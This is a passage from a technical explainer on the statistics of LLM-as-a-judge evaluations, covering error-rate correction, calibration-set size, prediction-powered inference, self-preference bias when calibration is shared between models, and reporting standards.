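After the correction, both judges give the true rate, although they still disagree on 120 responses. The correction estimates how many responses fail, but not which ones.

The same formula works for the result of a whole pipeline. If every dispute is resolved correctly, the final labels count 170 of the 200 true failures (85%) and 20 of the 800 good responses (2.5%) as failures. The formula corrects the reported failure rate of 19% to $(19 - 2.5)/(85 - 2.5) = 20\%$.

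The error rates must come from reference labels that also cover the cases where both judges agreed. The self-judge seemed to have a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% when measured against the resolved labels. With those rates, the formula changes 18% to 19%, which only reproduces the resolved count, including the errors that both judges made.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to judge models and shows when an uncorrected failure rate is too high or too low. A judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% overstates the failure rate when fewer than 25% of responses fail, because its false alarms outnumber the failures it misses, and understates it when more than 25% fail.

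The same judge therefore overstates the failure rates of good models and understates those of bad ones, which shrinks the differences between them. If the self-judge's error rates applied to two models with true failure rates of 10% and 30%, it would report 11.5% and 24.5%. The 20-point gap shrinks to 13 points because the formula multiplies it by $D - F$, called Youden's $J$, which is 0.65 here. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks good and bad responses as failures equally often, in which case no correction is possible.

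A judge's error rates may also differ between types of question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore describes a method that includes these rates in the estimate and can treat groups of responses separately.

### The cost of a small calibration set

In practice the evaluator has to estimate $D$ and $F$ from a calibration set, a group of responses that have both reference labels and verdicts from the judge. If the set contains $m_f$ failing and $m_p$ passing responses, and the judge has graded $n$ test responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

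$$\frac{1}{(D-F)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{t^2 D(1-D)}{m_f} + \frac{(1-t)^2 F(1-F)}{m_p}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the test, and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by $(D-F)^2$ makes all three larger, so a poor judge needs a much bigger set.

Suppose people label 200 random responses in the running example, separate from the 1,000 in the test, and find 40 failures and 160 passes. The self-judge's corrected rate is then 20%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 20%, but with a margin of 5.5 points. Even if the judge graded unlimited test responses, the corrected rate would have a margin of 6 points, so with this judge the corrected rate is always less precise than the human labels alone.

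Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero. The judge passes 30% of all responses and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected share of good responses is zero.

They also suggest choosing the mix of calibration cases deliberately. The evaluator starts with a pilot of about ten failing and ten passing responses, estimates which error rate adds more uncertainty, and collects more of the cases used to estimate that rate. For the self-judge, the best mix is roughly one failing response in three, compared with one in five in a random sample. This helps only if the evaluator has an easy way to find failures, such as an answer key.

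The correction is more useful when the evaluator can reuse old labels. It stays valid even if the share of failures differs between the new test and the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### How much labelling a judge can save

When the labels come from a random sample of the candidate's own responses, there is a better way to use them. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human failure rate in the labelled sample. It then uses the judge to check whether that sample was unusually hard or easy:

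$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate on the test} - \text{judge's rate on the sample}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose people fail 22% of the sample, the judge fails 20% of the sample and 18% of the full test, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The sample seems to have been slightly harder than the full test, so the estimate drops to $22 + 0.6 \times (18 - 20) = 20.8\%$. With 200 human labels and the self-judge from the running example, this method has a margin of about 4.4 points. Reaching the same margin with human labels alone would take about 320 labels.

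Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of saving. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many responses the judge grades. The result assumes that the evaluator picks the labelled cases at random. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the candidate's responses are, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labelling.

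In the running example, 90% of the self-judge's verdicts and 80% of the candidate's responses are correct, so that last condition doesn't hold. But $\rho^2$ is about 0.46, so the 200 labels can't be worth more than about 370. A judge that is 90% accurate can save less work than that figure suggests, because most of its correct verdicts are easy passes.

In experiments on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The models are old, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on their age. The saving can be larger when judging is much easier than answering, for example when the judge has a verified reference answer.

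### Sharing one calibration between two models

Labeling every model's responses is expensive, so an evaluator may measure the judge's error rates on one model's responses and use them to correct another model's score. Self-preference makes this risky. Suppose the candidate in the running example judges both itself and a rival. It catches 70% of its own failures and 85% of the rival's, but the evaluator measures its error rates as a judge only on the rival's responses.

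| Responses from | True failure rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Judge reports | Corrected with the rival's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 20% | 70% | 5% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Rival | 17% | 85% | 5% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

The candidate is 3 points worse than the rival but looks better both before and after the correction. The correction slightly widens this false lead because it divides both rates by the rival's $D - F$ of 0.8. Correcting with separate error rates would have given 20% and 17%.

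In general, if the judge's rates are $D_1$ and $F_1$ on the model being corrected and $D_2$ and $F_2$ on the calibration model, the corrected failure rate is wrong by

$$\frac{t(D_1 - D_2) + (1-t)(F_1 - F_2)}{D_2 - F_2}.$$

More labels for the calibration model won't reduce this error. They will only make the confidence interval narrower around the wrong value.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, led to the correct answer. The shared calibration used only Qwen's responses.

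| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (accuracy) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was actually ahead, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Separate calibration avoided this confident error, but its interval was too uninformative to use. Prediction-powered inference gave the right leader, with an estimated lead three times its true size.

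Self-preference can't explain this reversal, because Mistral Large wrote neither set of responses. Its detection rates were similar for the two models (35% for Gemma 3 and 40% for Qwen), but it wrongly failed 25% of Gemma 3's correct responses and only 1% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B, a second judge from the same family as Gemma 3, also wrongly failed 25% of Gemma 3's correct responses, so the cause may lie in the responses themselves. If Gemma 3 often gave the right letter with little reasoning, a judge that saw only the reasoning would have had good reason to fail those responses.

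Before trusting a correction, Fiedler recommends checking $D - F$ for each model and the difference between the two values. In the biology test, $D - F$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against using a shared calibration. On maths questions the difference was small enough to be chance, but shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly level. A small difference therefore doesn't make sharing safe when the models are close, although a large one is enough to rule it out.

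### Learning the error rates from several models

Jain and colleagues used calibration labels from several earlier models at once. Each of their 14 judges graded feedback from all 14 models, giving 196 acceptance rates. They assumed that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, so each acceptance rate depends on three unknowns: the share of the model's feedback that is valid, the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. They used regression to estimate the 42 values that best fitted all 196 rates and also matched the human labels available for some models.

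The judges' verdicts needed a large correction because most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. When the regression used no human labels, its maximum error across the six labelled models was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, it did about as well as the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its reported maximum error was 1.2 points.

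That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Calibrating on five of the six models left only one to test, so the maximum error was just that model's error. The 1.2 points is the average over the six possible choices of test model. The models were also similar, since five of the six had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that the test model matches the average of the other five, without using any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression does better, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a new model that is much weaker or makes a different kind of mistake.

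Labelling the feedback from five of the models also took people about 200 hours. The method suits a developer who already has such labels and regularly tests similar models on the same task. It doesn't remove self-preference, because it assumes that each judge treats its own responses the same way as other models' responses.

### Ranking without reference labels

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to rank the models. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge can do this without any reference labels if it gives pass-or-fail verdicts, has the same error rates for every candidate, and fails bad responses more often than good ones. The reported rate $F + t(D-F)$ then rises with the true rate, so the ranking is right even though the rates are wrong. If each judge has the same error rates for every candidate except itself, two judges and at least four candidates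 are enough to rank them, as long as the evaluator ignores the self-judgments.

This no longer works with three or more score levels. Suppose a pass earns one point and a partial pass earns half a point. The judge gives model A 70% partial passes and 30% fails, and gives model B 20% passes, 20% partial passes and 60% fails. If these verdicts are right, A leads by 35 points to 30. But the judge might be calling half of all true passes "partial". In that case, 40% of B's responses are true passes, and B leads by 40 points to 35. Both explanations fit the verdicts perfectly, and more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't show which is right.

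An evaluator who adds a middle verdict for difficult cases must decide how much it is worth, such as half a point. The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping "ambiguous" outside the score and reporting a range.

### What a report should publish

Readers need at least enough information to recount the results under a different rule. The table shows the entries for the running example. They use the resolver's 30 fails, 60 passes and 30 ambiguous cases, and the earlier audit of one in five agreed verdicts.

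| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Verdicts from the two judges | Both fail 150, both pass 730, only the self-judge fails 30, only the cross-judge fails 90 |
| Invalid verdicts, by judge and cause | None |
| Rulings on the disputes | 30 fail, 60 pass, 30 ambiguous |
| Failure rate before the audit | 18.0% to 21.0% |
| Audit of the agreed verdicts | 6 of 146 passes and 4 of 30 fails overturned |
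| Failure rate after the audit | 19.0% to 22.0% |
| Margin of error beyond each end | About 3.7 points, from the audit and the choice of questions |
| Judges' detection and false-alarm rates | Self-judge 70% and 5%, cross-judge 80% and 10% |
| Labels behind those rates | 40 failing and 160 passing responses from the same candidate |

The report should also name the exact version of each judge, give its prompt and settings, and disclose any known relation to the candidate. It should state who resolved the disputes, what the resolver saw, and whether the evaluator chose the counting rule before seeing the results. If it gives a corrected failure rate, it should also give the uncorrected rate beside it.

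Comparing models requires each judge's error rates for each model separately, with confidence intervals. Fiedler adds in a checklist that the evaluator should explain what those intervals cover, since an interval based only on the number of test questions leaves out the uncertainty in the calibration. If a judge is poor, or much better at grading one model than the other, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.
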